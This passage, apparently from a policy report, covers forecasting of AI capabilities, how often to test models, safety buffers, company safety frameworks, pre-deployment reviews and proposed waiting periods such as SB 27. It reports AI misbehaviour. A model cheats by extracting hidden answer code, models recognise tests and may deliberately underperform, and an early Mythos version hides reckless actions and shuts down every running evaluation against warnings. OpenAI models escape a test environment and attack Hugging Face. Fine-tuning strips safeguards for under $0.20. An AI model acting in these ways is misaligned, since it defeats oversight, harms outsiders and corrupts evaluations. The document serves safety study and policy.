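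Cheating also makes forecasting harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The task length METR calculated for the model depended heavily on how it counted such attempts, so a forecaster would have had no firm point from which to extend the curve.

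### Rare behaviour

The methods described so far predict what a model will be able to do. Developers also want to know how often a model will do the harmful things it can do. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one request in a million. A test with a thousand requests has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching this, but ten million requests from the public will produce about ten cases.

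*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a study from Anthropic, estimates how likely a model is to produce a harmful output for each test request, even if that probability is tiny, instead of waiting for a harmful answer to appear. The researchers then take the highest probability in the set and observe how it rises as the set grows. They found that the risk from the worst requests follows a power law in the number of requests, so a test can support a forecast for a deployment orders of magnitude larger.

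The forecast holds only if the test requests resemble those that users will send. The study suggests drawing them from past use or a small trial release, and treats deliberately searching for harmful requests as a separate approach. Someone determined to get help with a weapon will search that way, so the forecast works better for accidents and ordinary misuse than for a patient attacker.

This method also needs a finished model. Before a run, a developer can apply it only to the previous model, and the new training may change that model's tendencies. The method is better suited to deciding how widely to release a model, and the study proposes using it during deployment to estimate how much longer the model can be used at low risk. None of the methods described here forecasts whether a model that does not yet exist will deceive its users or resist control.

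### The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra

A recent result is a hard test of these methods. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on Zero Energy, the institute's most difficult simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into it. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. These conditions make the test easier than a real attack, but the change from one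 model to the next was still abrupt.

A forecaster who had only GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero on Zero Energy would have had nothing to extrapolate from, because a model can score zero whether it is one step from success or far from it.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, found in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GPT-5.6 Sol was only "slightly stronger" than GPT-5.5. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* then reported a large gain, where anyone who expected the next step to be like the last would have predicted a small one. The table below gives that report's results on FrontierCyber, which tests attacks on real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks from start to finish.

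| Share of challenges solved | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Irregular's simplest set of tasks would not have helped, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved all 22 of the set's medium and hard challenges at least once.

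The trend in task length would have given a closer forecast. About four and a half months passed between METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June and AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a forecaster would have expected the later model to handle tasks about twice as long. Whether that was enough for Zero Energy depended on how close GPT-5.6 Sol had come to succeeding, and nobody could tell that from its score of zero.

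Another clue came from an older, easier AISI network, which takes 32 steps to overcome. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed the full attack on it. A careful forecaster could have concluded that weakly defended networks would soon offer no challenge and that harder ones would be threatened next. AISI had reached much the same view and was building harder networks, but it underestimated the speed of progress. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

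This is one case, and it attracted attention because it was a surprise. A forecast that GPT-6 Astra would leap ahead on everything would have been wrong about the elite challenges, since neither model solved any of them. But the error on Zero Energy was more dangerous because it was an underestimate. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for hacking ability, and its early tests of Astra could not rule out "Critical", which calls for safeguards even during development. A company that had planned its security for another small step would have had too little protection in place while the model was still in training.

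### Making permission to train depend on a forecast

*Certified Safe* proposes making forecasts a legal requirement for large training runs. A company that plans to use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model would first need a regulator's permission. Its application would describe the model, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. It would also predict how the model will perform at various checkpoints during training, with a tolerance range for each prediction. The regulator would examine the reasoning behind these predictions and use the predictions to decide what safety and security the run needs.

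During training, the company tests the checkpoints and compares the results with its predictions. If a result falls outside the predicted range, the company must revise its later predictions. If the revised predictions are much higher, it must increase security, and in extreme cases the regulator can stop the run. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and should still improve substantially.

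This arrangement has an advantage over a single forecast because errors come to light before training ends. But it also gives companies a reason to understate the danger, since a high prediction brings expensive requirements. *Certified Safe* argues that the incentives balance, because a company that overestimates the danger pays for protection it doesn't need, while one that underestimates it risks a pause and closer scrutiny.

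Whether they balance depends on how good the checkpoint tests are. Suppose extra security costs 10, in arbitrary units, and the regulator demands it whenever the reported chance that a model will reach a dangerous level is at least 20%. A company privately puts the chance at 30%. If it reports that figure, it pays 10 for certain. If it reports 10%, it pays only if the model reaches that level and the checkpoint tests reveal it, forcing a pause. With tests that catch 60% of dangerous models, the probability of this is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so underreporting is a bad bet only if a pause would cost the company more than 10 / 0.18, or about 56. A pause might cost that much in a very large run, because chips would sit idle and the product would be delayed. But if the tests catch only 20% of dangerous models, the pause would have to cost more than about 167.

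The company also runs the checkpoint tests, so if it puts little effort into elicitation, its low scores will match its low prediction. *Certified Safe* recognises that companies might report results fraudulently and calls for regulators to have broad powers of inspection, but it is much harder to prove that a company tested half-heartedly than that it reported a false number.

A company can produce a low forecast without lying. AISI's two estimates of the doubling time, made three months apart, lead to forecasts for the following year that differ by a factor of two. A company that wanted less regulation could have kept using the older estimate and defended it as a published government figure. The regulator could limit this freedom by choosing the forecasting method itself. It could also base the required security on the top of the company's tolerance range rather than the middle. A company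 that gave a wide range to avoid missing its prediction would then have to pay for the security required at the top of that range.

### Decisions that a forecast can support

How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on what happens if it is wrong. Adding security because a forecast was too high wastes some money, but leaving it out because a forecast was too low may let thieves steal a dangerous model. AISI's hacking forecasts have recently been too low, so developers should plan security for a model much more capable than the central estimate and schedule more checkpoint tests than that estimate alone would justify.

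Forecasts can also show when to start building the next test. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, which is longer than some training runs. A developer or institute that waits until its tests are too easy for a model will have nothing hard enough to measure it with. If GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completes one network, that is reason enough to start building another, even without an accurate forecast of when a model will need it.

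A worrying forecast can justify postponing a run or making it smaller, because the developer can still go ahead once it has better protection. A reassuring forecast may be enough to let a run begin, but only if the developer tests the checkpoints and is prepared to stop. The forecast cannot replace those tests, because the skills that matter most are often ones at which every earlier model has scored zero.

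## How often should tests be repeated during training and after release?

A model can pass a capability threshold between two tests, so developers act at an alert threshold, a score lower than the one that marks danger. The gap between the two scores is the safety buffer, and developers who test less often need a larger buffer.

### The interval and the buffer

The buffer has to cover both the improvement a model can make before safeguards are ready and any error in its test score. If a model scores just below the alert threshold, the developer continues training and learns nothing more until the next test, by which time the model may have improved by almost a full interval's growth. It keeps improving while staff check the new result and strengthen the safeguards. The first score may also have been too low because the testers failed to elicit everything the model could do.

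Developers can express a score as the effective compute at which they would expect a model to reach it. The allowances then multiply:

B = G × R × E

The buffer (B) is the growth in effective compute between tests (G), multiplied by the growth while the developer responds (R) and the factor by which a test may understate the model's ability (E). A developer that tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, expects 1.5-fold growth during its response and allows for a twofold error needs a buffer of 4 × 1.5 × 2 = 12. It should set the alert at the ability it expects from a model with one-twelfth of the effective compute that would make a model dangerous.

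If a model becomes dangerous at 120 units of effective compute, the alert should be set at 10. In the worst case, a model tests at 9.9 and nobody reacts, but its true figure is 19.8. It reaches 79 by the next test and 119 by the time the developer has responded, just short of danger. With a sixfold buffer, the alert would be set at 20. A model that tested at 19.9 could really be at 39.8 and would reach 159 by the next test, so the alert would come after the model had become dangerous.

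A developer that finds a twelvefold buffer too cautious can halve it to 6 by testing at every twofold rise instead. It can also improve its elicitation. Reducing the error from twofold to 1.2-fold lowers the buffer to 7.2 without extra tests. But both remedies need the same staff. If testing twice as often leaves them so rushed that the possible error grows from twofold to fourfold, the buffer returns to 2 × 1.5 × 4 = 12.

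### Counting in months

For abilities that grow at a steady rate over time, such as the length of task a model can complete, a developer can work in months. If the task length doubles every d months, the developer tests every t months and needs r months to respond, then

alert threshold = capability threshold × 2^(−(t + r) / d)

Suppose the length of tasks a model can complete doubles every four months, and a developer tests quarterly and needs one month to act. Task length can then double in the four months between one test and the end of the response to the next, so the alert should be set at half the capability threshold. If the threshold is eight-hour tasks, the developer should act at four hours. A model that passes four hours the day after a test will go unnoticed for three months, leaving the developer one month to act. If the tests might also understate the task length by half, the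 alert should be set at two hours.

The table gives the alert threshold as a share of the capability threshold, with one month to respond and no allowance for measurement error.

| Time between tests | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 3 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 6 months | 55% | 30% | 9% |

An alert at 9% of the threshold is of little use because models would trigger it long before they were dangerous, and staff would learn to ignore it. A developer that expects such fast progress has to test more often.

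The doubling time is uncertain. AISI's estimate for hacking tasks fell from 8 months to 4.7 within three months. A developer that tested quarterly and trusted the older figure would have set its alert at 71% of the threshold. Over the four months of waiting and responding, a model improving at the newer rate would have improved by a factor of 1.8 from that level, ending about 28% past the threshold. The buffer should therefore be based on the fastest plausible rate, since alerting too early usually does less harm than alerting too late.

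These calculations assume that ability grows fairly smoothly. No alert threshold on AISI's hardest network could have warned of GPT-6 Astra, because its predecessor had scored zero and a threshold cannot be set lower than that. The warning has to come from an easier test of the same skill, on which models already have some success.

Tests spaced by compute also fall unevenly within a training run. Suppose a 12-week run uses a steady number of chips and ends with ten times the effective compute of the previous model. It matches the previous model after about eight days and reaches four times that level before the end of the fifth week. Effective compute then grows by only another factor of 2.5 over the remaining seven weeks, so testing at every fourfold increase requires no further test until the run is over. Testing at every doubling adds tests in the third and tenth weeks.

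### What companies promised, and what they promise now

The early frontier safety frameworks set numerical testing intervals. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to test at every fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every three months, with a sixfold buffer. Dividing six by four leaves a factor of 1.5 to cover growth during the tests and all measurement error. That margin is thin, because better elicitation can raise scores substantially. OpenAI (2023) chose a twofold interval in the trial version of its framework that December. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold rise and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

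The later OpenAI and Google DeepMind rules in the table are the ones METR excerpted in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Company | Early rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold rise or three months (2023) | Risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models (2026) |
| OpenAI | Twofold rise (2023) | Each frontier release, and major changes to a released model (2025) |
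| Google DeepMind | Sixfold rise or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | First release, then any version with meaningful new abilities (2025) |

None of the three still specifies how much compute must increase to trigger a test, and only Anthropic still sets a time limit. Some companies further from the frontier still set numerical triggers or schedules. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test quarterly, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Microsoft runs a first round of tests during pretraining, after pretraining and again before release, then repeats them at least every six months. It assesses any model that looks close to the frontier in more depth.

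Anthropic has explained the changes to its testing interval in the most detail. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished its latest round of tests only three days after the three-month deadline. It said its teams had used the extra time to improve their elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The changelog in its policy adds that teams on the three-month cycle had to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods.

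In the same revision, Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's abilities, because the science could not yet support a precise figure. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish such a buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the danger small while abilities grew smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future.

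These are fair reasons to distrust the number six, but a longer interval requires a larger buffer. Anthropic's current policy gives a ninefold rise in effective compute as an example of a year's normal progress. At that pace, effective compute grows 1.7-fold in three months and threefold in six. Allowing for a month to respond and a twofold error, quarterly tests need a buffer of about 4.2 and six-monthly tests about 7.2, so the old buffer would have been enough for the old interval but not for the new one.

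At the same pace, effective compute would take about seven and a half months to rise fourfold and nearly ten to rise sixfold, so each rule's three-month limit would normally have come due first. The compute limits would have mattered mainly during a large training run, when effective compute rises much faster than it does over a whole year.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it reported that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. These tests could no longer show that a model was safe, but passing them did not prove that it was dangerous. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

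Changing the interval between tests doesn't solve that problem. If a decisive test takes nine months and new models arrive every four, the developer will have replaced each model before its result is ready. The developer can still learn how well the quick tests predict the slow ones. In the meantime, it has to assume that the threshold may have been crossed. Anthropic put the stronger safeguards in place while it was still unsure.

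Under the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026, each of Anthropic's risk reports covers its models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards and the overall level of risk. Between reports, the company publishes separate analyses of significantly more capable models. It publishes these on release or, for a model in internal use, within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

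The policy sets how often Anthropic publishes risk reports but lets the company choose when to run the tests behind them. In July, Anthropic began allowing a report to describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so that staff need not add very recent developments at short notice. On a six-month cycle, the latest report can therefore be seven months out of date just before the next one appears. In that time, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow 2.8-fold at the doubling time AISI estimated in February. The separate analyses should fill much of this gap, but they depend on Anthropic judging that a model is "significantly" more capable, and it needs recent tests to make that judgement.

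The case against rushed, shallow testing is strong, but companies can avoid it without giving up fixed calendar limits. Microsoft keeps such a limit for quick tests and reserves slow tests for the models that need them. This works where quick tests can still rule out danger, but for the strongest models they can no longer do so in much of biology.

### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For full marks on evaluation frequency, a company must commit to repeating its tests regularly with the strongest elicitation it can manage, so that the tests reflect improvements made since the last round. It must also set the frequency by both time and growth in effective compute, and give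 clear reasons for its choice.

| Company | Score for evaluation frequency |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% |
| Naver | 90% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| G42, Magic | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% |
| Amazon, Cohere, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | 0% |

OpenAI, Meta and Amazon scored zero even though METR counted their frameworks among the nine that cover when or how often to test. All three companies describe occasions for testing, such as a new release or a major update, but none commits to a regular interval. Rules based only on such occasions don't require a new test when a model stays on the market unchanged, even if people find better ways to use it.

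The scores measure written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it promises. Naver earned 90% for something its framework describes as a goal. Anthropic earned 100% for the version of its policy in force in 2025, under which it would "routinely" run a preliminary check to see whether a model had become notably more capable. The policy did not specify how often "routinely" meant, so the six-month limit was less strict than it looked. The 2026 policy would probably score lower because it no longer includes the compute trigger. The graders, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, disclose that their organisation helped to write G42's framework.

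Frequency counts for only about 1.25% of the overall grade under the paper's weightings. Naver therefore came near the bottom overall with 10%, and OpenAI came second with 33%.

Under a related criterion, companies get credit for explaining how they allow for improvements to a model after the test, for instance by stating a safety margin and justifying it with forecasts. No company scored above 50%, and seven of the twelve scored 10% or less.

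### Which checkpoint to test

Testing at well-chosen intervals helps little if the developer tests the wrong version of the model. The earliest checkpoints are easy to underestimate, because their training is incomplete and base models follow instructions poorly.

Meta measured part of this effect in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In the last phase of pretraining, it made gradually smaller adjustments to the model's weights while training on especially good data. This phase raised the 8-billion-weight model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 24%, but the gain for the 405-billion-weight model was negligible. A test of the small model just before this phase would have missed much of its mathematical ability, and testers could not have safely assumed that the large model would improve by the same amount.

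Developers can reduce the problem by briefly post-training a copy of the checkpoint before they test it. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would at minimum fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. Its first policy called for using 1% of the training compute for elicitation, but the company dropped that figure in 2024 because such details might go out of date.

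Reinforcement learning creates a different difficulty, because it can add a great deal of ability with little computing power. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a base model with rewards for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The model's score on AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This stage took about 100,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of the roughly 2.8 million used to train the base model.

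A developer that counted only compute would have recorded a 1.04-fold rise, too small to require a new test under a twofold, fourfold or sixfold rule. Anthropic's 2024 policy partly avoided this problem by judging the fourfold rise from the model's performance on automated tests. That method is better, but the automated tests have to cover the skills that reinforcement learning improves. It is safest to repeat the dangerous capability evaluations after each substantial stage of reinforcement learning, regardless of how much compute it used.

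Testing only the finished model would miss the early warning. It also raises a problem for alignment evaluations, because capable models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models have become far more capable since, so later ones are likely to do better.

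A single model can also become more likely to recognise tests as its training proceeds. For its Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (2025), Anthropic compared the internal signals that the finished model and a checkpoint from early in post-training produced on alignment tests. Signals associated with fake or suspicious content were stronger in the finished model. When the researchers suppressed some of these signals, it misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on recognising that the situation was artificial. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep making a strong case against sabotage, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

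An early post-training checkpoint may show more of how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, but that version will never reach users. The finished model matters most, but it is also the most likely to recognise a test. Developers can learn more by running the same tests on several checkpoints. If a bad behaviour disappears between two checkpoints while signs of test recognition stay flat, the training probably removed it. If those signs increase at the same time, developers should not treat the improvement as real until they have tried more realistic tests or suppressed the recognition directly.

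A model might also deliberately do badly on a capability test when it recognises one. Testing at several checkpoints gives a developer earlier scores to compare, and a score that falls from one checkpoint to the next, with no change in training to explain it, is a reason to investigate.

### Testing a released model again

People can find ways to improve a released model's performance without changing its weights. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the mathematics problems in GSM8K raised an OpenAI model's score from 10.4% to 40.7%.

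Software built around a model can matter even more. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI noted that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of real programming problems in a test set with an early set of tools and 28.3% with a later one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, gained proportionally less from better tools, but its score still nearly doubled in the comparison by Pimpale and colleagues.

For many such improvements, Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, estimated how much more training compute would have raised a model's benchmark score by the same amount. Most of the improvements they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates are rough because they come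 from published results rather than new experiments, and each applies to particular tasks.

Even so, these improvements make the buffer harder to set. One fivefold improvement is larger than the fourfold interval in the first example. If a developer tested a model only once and wanted the buffer to cover a later improvement of that size, it would need a buffer of 12 × 5 = 60. An alert set that low would go off for models that posed no danger. Testing again is a better solution, because the buffer then has to cover only the improvements that people find before the next round. This was the purpose of Anthropic's six-month limit in 2024. The company used calendar months because it could not measure the effect of these improvements more precisely.

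Fine-tuning can also undo safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. Afterwards the model complied with a wide range of harmful requests. A developer that plans to let customers fine-tune a model needs to test its safeguards again before opening the service, even if it has just tested the model.

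OpenAI's 2025 framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model. Under the framework, OpenAI reassesses a released model before a significant change, such as enabling fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding major features, if the earlier assessment would no longer reasonably apply. But outsiders can improve a model without any such change, and OpenAI may not know when they have done so. A limit on the time between tests, such as Microsoft's six months, ensures that the model is retested even then.

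Google DeepMind reassesses new versions of a model until it retires the model or deploys a more capable one. Stopping then makes sense for capability tests, because someone seeking dangerous help would normally prefer the stronger model, but it makes less sense for safeguard tests. If the older model remains available with weaker filters, an attacker may get more from it than from its well-guarded successor, especially once new tools have narrowed the difference in ability.

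Repeating every test each time would be wasteful, so a developer can begin with the tasks that the model narrowly failed, using the best prompts and tools developed since the last round, and test further if the model now succeeds. Models that were close to an alert threshold at release should be retested first. Once a model's weights are published, the developer can no longer change who has access, but can still use new results to warn defenders and to help decide whether to publish the next model's weights.

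## How long should a model be tested before its developer puts it to work?

An AI model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it, so a developer that waits until the weeks before release to test it may be too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made this case in January 2025. Testing just before sale works for cars, toys and medicines because the main danger is to the customer. METR compared powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strong precautions long before deployment.

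### Harm before release

METR was worried that thieves could copy the model's weights and that employees could secretly use the model for ideological or practical ends. It also worried that AI agents could pursue goals nobody gave them, for instance by sabotaging research, copying their own weights off the company's computers or winning human supporters through persuasion or coercion.

These dangers begin at different times. Theft becomes possible as soon as there are weights worth stealing. METR pointed out that a company that stops using a model still has the weights, so they can still be stolen. Even a test before internal use comes late for preventing theft, so developers have to base security on forecasts and tests of checkpoints. Employees can misuse a model once they have access, so the internal rollout is the natural deadline for testing that risk. Developers could lose control of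 an agent even earlier, during training or fine-tuning.

METR wanted companies to keep testing models before release, since this can still prevent a lot of misuse by customers. It also asked them to forecast better, secure weights before building stronger models, monitor internal use and, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

METR's concern became real in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, reported a security breach. The following week, OpenAI said that its unreleased models had caused the breach while it was evaluating their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) (see also Moon, 2026, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*). Several copies of the models had worked together to escape the closed test environment, according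 to IFP, a think tank. They took over a cluster of OpenAI's computers and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. Anthropic and AISI have since reported similar but less complex incidents.

The breach is strong evidence that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but weaker evidence for testing earlier, because the harm came from a test. An evaluation of hacking ability gives the model tools and a reason to use them, so it may be the most dangerous thing the model has done up to that point. The developer therefore has to check the test environment's containment and monitoring before it runs the most demanding tests. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI on similar grounds. He claims that the company did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing, White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

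### A 24-hour review

IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a new 24-hour review that came before Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview more broadly as an agent. The table of contents of Anthropic's system card for the model, which reports its test results, lists a section on an alignment assessment before internal deployment. An online guide to the system card calls the review a first for Anthropic, and *Section 1* of the guide dates the model's internal availability to February 24, 2026.

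During those 24 hours, Anthropic kept the model out of tools such as Claude Code, which let it work on software by itself. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an anonymous summary of the card. They tried to get the model to smuggle out its own weights and checked whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities. They also replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's own programmers and monitored what the model did with them.

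Replaying real work is a good use of a short review because the tasks resemble what the model will do next. But a day was not enough to rule out rare problems. In the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic reported that the model was so reliable in testing and early internal use that staff used it broadly, often giving it more access and less supervision than earlier models. In rare cases, though, it took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions of it sometimes appeared to hide that they had done so. Once, when a user asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down every evaluation running on the system, despite explicit warnings to be careful.

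Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic judged the final model much improved. This is reassuring for customers but not for the company's staff, who may work with those earlier versions. A review of one early version is also weak evidence about the next one if training has changed the model in between.

The 30-day deadline in Anthropic's general policy does not fill that gap, because a riskier internal model may have been in use for weeks before the company publishes its analysis. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal that the law require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or starts using one internally. He would also let the government block internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.

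### What more days can buy

The length of a useful test depends partly on how rare the problem is. If a model does something harmful in a fraction p of its tasks, and testers run n independent tasks, the chance of seeing at least one case is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model at once on tasks that take eight hours each, it can complete 3,000 tasks a day.

| Length of test | Problem in 1 of 10,000 tasks | Problem in 1 of 100,000 tasks |
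|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 26% | 3% |
| 10 days | 95% | 26% |
| 14 days | 99% | 34% |
| 60 days | Almost 100% | 83% |
| 90 days | Almost 100% | 93% |

A one-day review would probably miss a problem that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, but a ten-day review would probably find it. Such a problem matters inside a company that gives its models 10,000 tasks a day, because it would occur about once a day on average.

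The developer could also use ten times as many copies and get the ten-day result in one day. Extra computing power can replace calendar time as long as the tasks are short and someone can check the results. If monitoring software flags 1% of 30,000 transcripts, people have 300 to read. Five people reading 20 a day each need three days, and they may need much longer to find out why the model behaved as it did.

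A two-week test cannot show how a model behaves after three weeks on the same project, however many copies the developer runs. The same problem arises with models that have long memories and with large groups of cooperating agents. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) gives this as a reason to lengthen tests as models become more capable. If a model will work on projects for a month, its developer should either test it for about a month or limit how long it may work before someone restarts it.

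The percentages in the table are also upper limits, since they assume that testers recognise the harmful action and that the model behaves in tests as it does at work. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural test suite, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, according to the same anonymous summary. Running the same artificial test for more days would not help with this problem.

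A small pilot can help because it tests the model on real tasks. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview drew on reports from pilot use as well as formal tests. A developer could let a few dozen staff use the model with restricted permissions and close monitoring, then widen access if nothing goes wrong. The pilot carries some risk, but far less than giving every engineer an agent that can change the company's most valuable systems.

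In the worked example of early and late tests, the expected loss with the late test alone was 2.92 per model when some of the harm came before the test and 2.02 when none did. As a rough estimate, a hold that let the developer run that test before any internal use would be worthwhile if the delay caused a loss of less than 0.9 per model, or a little over 2% of the harm a dangerous model would do. This assumes that all the early harm comes from internal use. A hold would not reduce the risk of theft, because the weights sit on the company's computers throughout, and it would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because testing continues during a hold.

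### Waiting periods

A waiting period sets a fixed minimum time between a model's training and a specified use of it. The developer cannot shorten the wait by declaring its tests finished. Several people proposed such rules in late 2026, some to allow time for testing and others to slow down AI models' role in building their successors, whether or not anyone tests the models during the wait.

Amodei proposes a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, in passages quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He regards self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, models write code that filters data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks this could soon be possible and no company should do it. To draw a line between the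 two, he proposes a law that would bar a significantly more capable model from improving future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and let a government agency extend the period substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a short version of this, a 14-day wait, "as an experiment". The wait covers only research on making AI more capable, so staff could still use a new model on its first day to maintain the company's ordinary software.

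annawang's design is mainly about testing. It bars all internal use except safety testing until a set number of days after the developer files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, and changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint. The auditor can therefore check later whether a model in use is the one the developer filed, without keeping a copy that someone could steal. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

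The fourth design is in California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, 2026. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the bill's "deployment lag". For a period after a frontier model's weights last changed, its developer could not use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use its outputs to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. The bill does not yet set the length of the lag.

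| Design | Length | When the clock starts | What it blocks | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | After training | Research to make future AI more capable | Other uses |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | After training | Improving future frontier models | Other uses |
| annawang's design | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | When the developer files the fingerprint | All internal use except safety testing | Further training of the same model; approved emergency use |
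| SB 27 | Not yet set | When the weights last changed | Automating frontier AI research; using the model's output to improve frontier models | Training, testing, serving customers, and safety and security work |

Starting the waiting period "after training" is vague for a company that alternates between training and testing for months. SB 27 is more precise, because any change to the weights restarts the waiting period. A company that updated its model every week under a 30-day wait would have to keep old copies, and the newest one it could use for research would always be at least 30 days old. However, the date of the last change is in the company's own records, which outsiders cannot easily check. In annawang's design, the auditor knows the starting date because it received the fingerprint, and a developer that files late only lengthens its own wait.

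Filing also lets the wait overlap with training. If a developer files a checkpoint every Friday and the wait is 10 days, staff can start using each one on the second Monday after it was filed. They always have a version between 10 and 17 days old. annawang considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint as well, but decided against it because developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing, and their methods would keep improving during the pause, so the next model might make a bigger jump.

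SB 27 lets a model answer customers' questions, which makes sense if the aim is to slow AI research. But if the aim is to test a model before it can do damage, a rule that covers only research leaves a large gap. An agent that maintains ordinary software could leak data or sabotage a system on its first day, and neither Anthropic's 14-day wait nor SB 27's lag would keep it from that work. For Mythos Preview, the 24-hour review was the hold that covered such work.

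annawang's design closes the gap but needs an exception for emergencies. Suppose a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained one that could counter it. The auditor could approve early use of that one checkpoint for that one incident, and a standards body or the legislature would then confirm or revoke the approval. Without such an exception, a safety rule could keep defenders from using their best tool.

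Delaying only the public release is a different policy, and it can make matters worse. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a note on one of the AI Futures Project's blogs, warns against it unless the company also delays development and internal use. One concern, which IFP describes, is that a company gains economic and political power as the models it uses internally get further ahead of those available to everyone else. Keeping a model from the public for four months is therefore not the kind of pause discussed here if the company uses the model to build its next one during that time.

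### What else SB 27 would do

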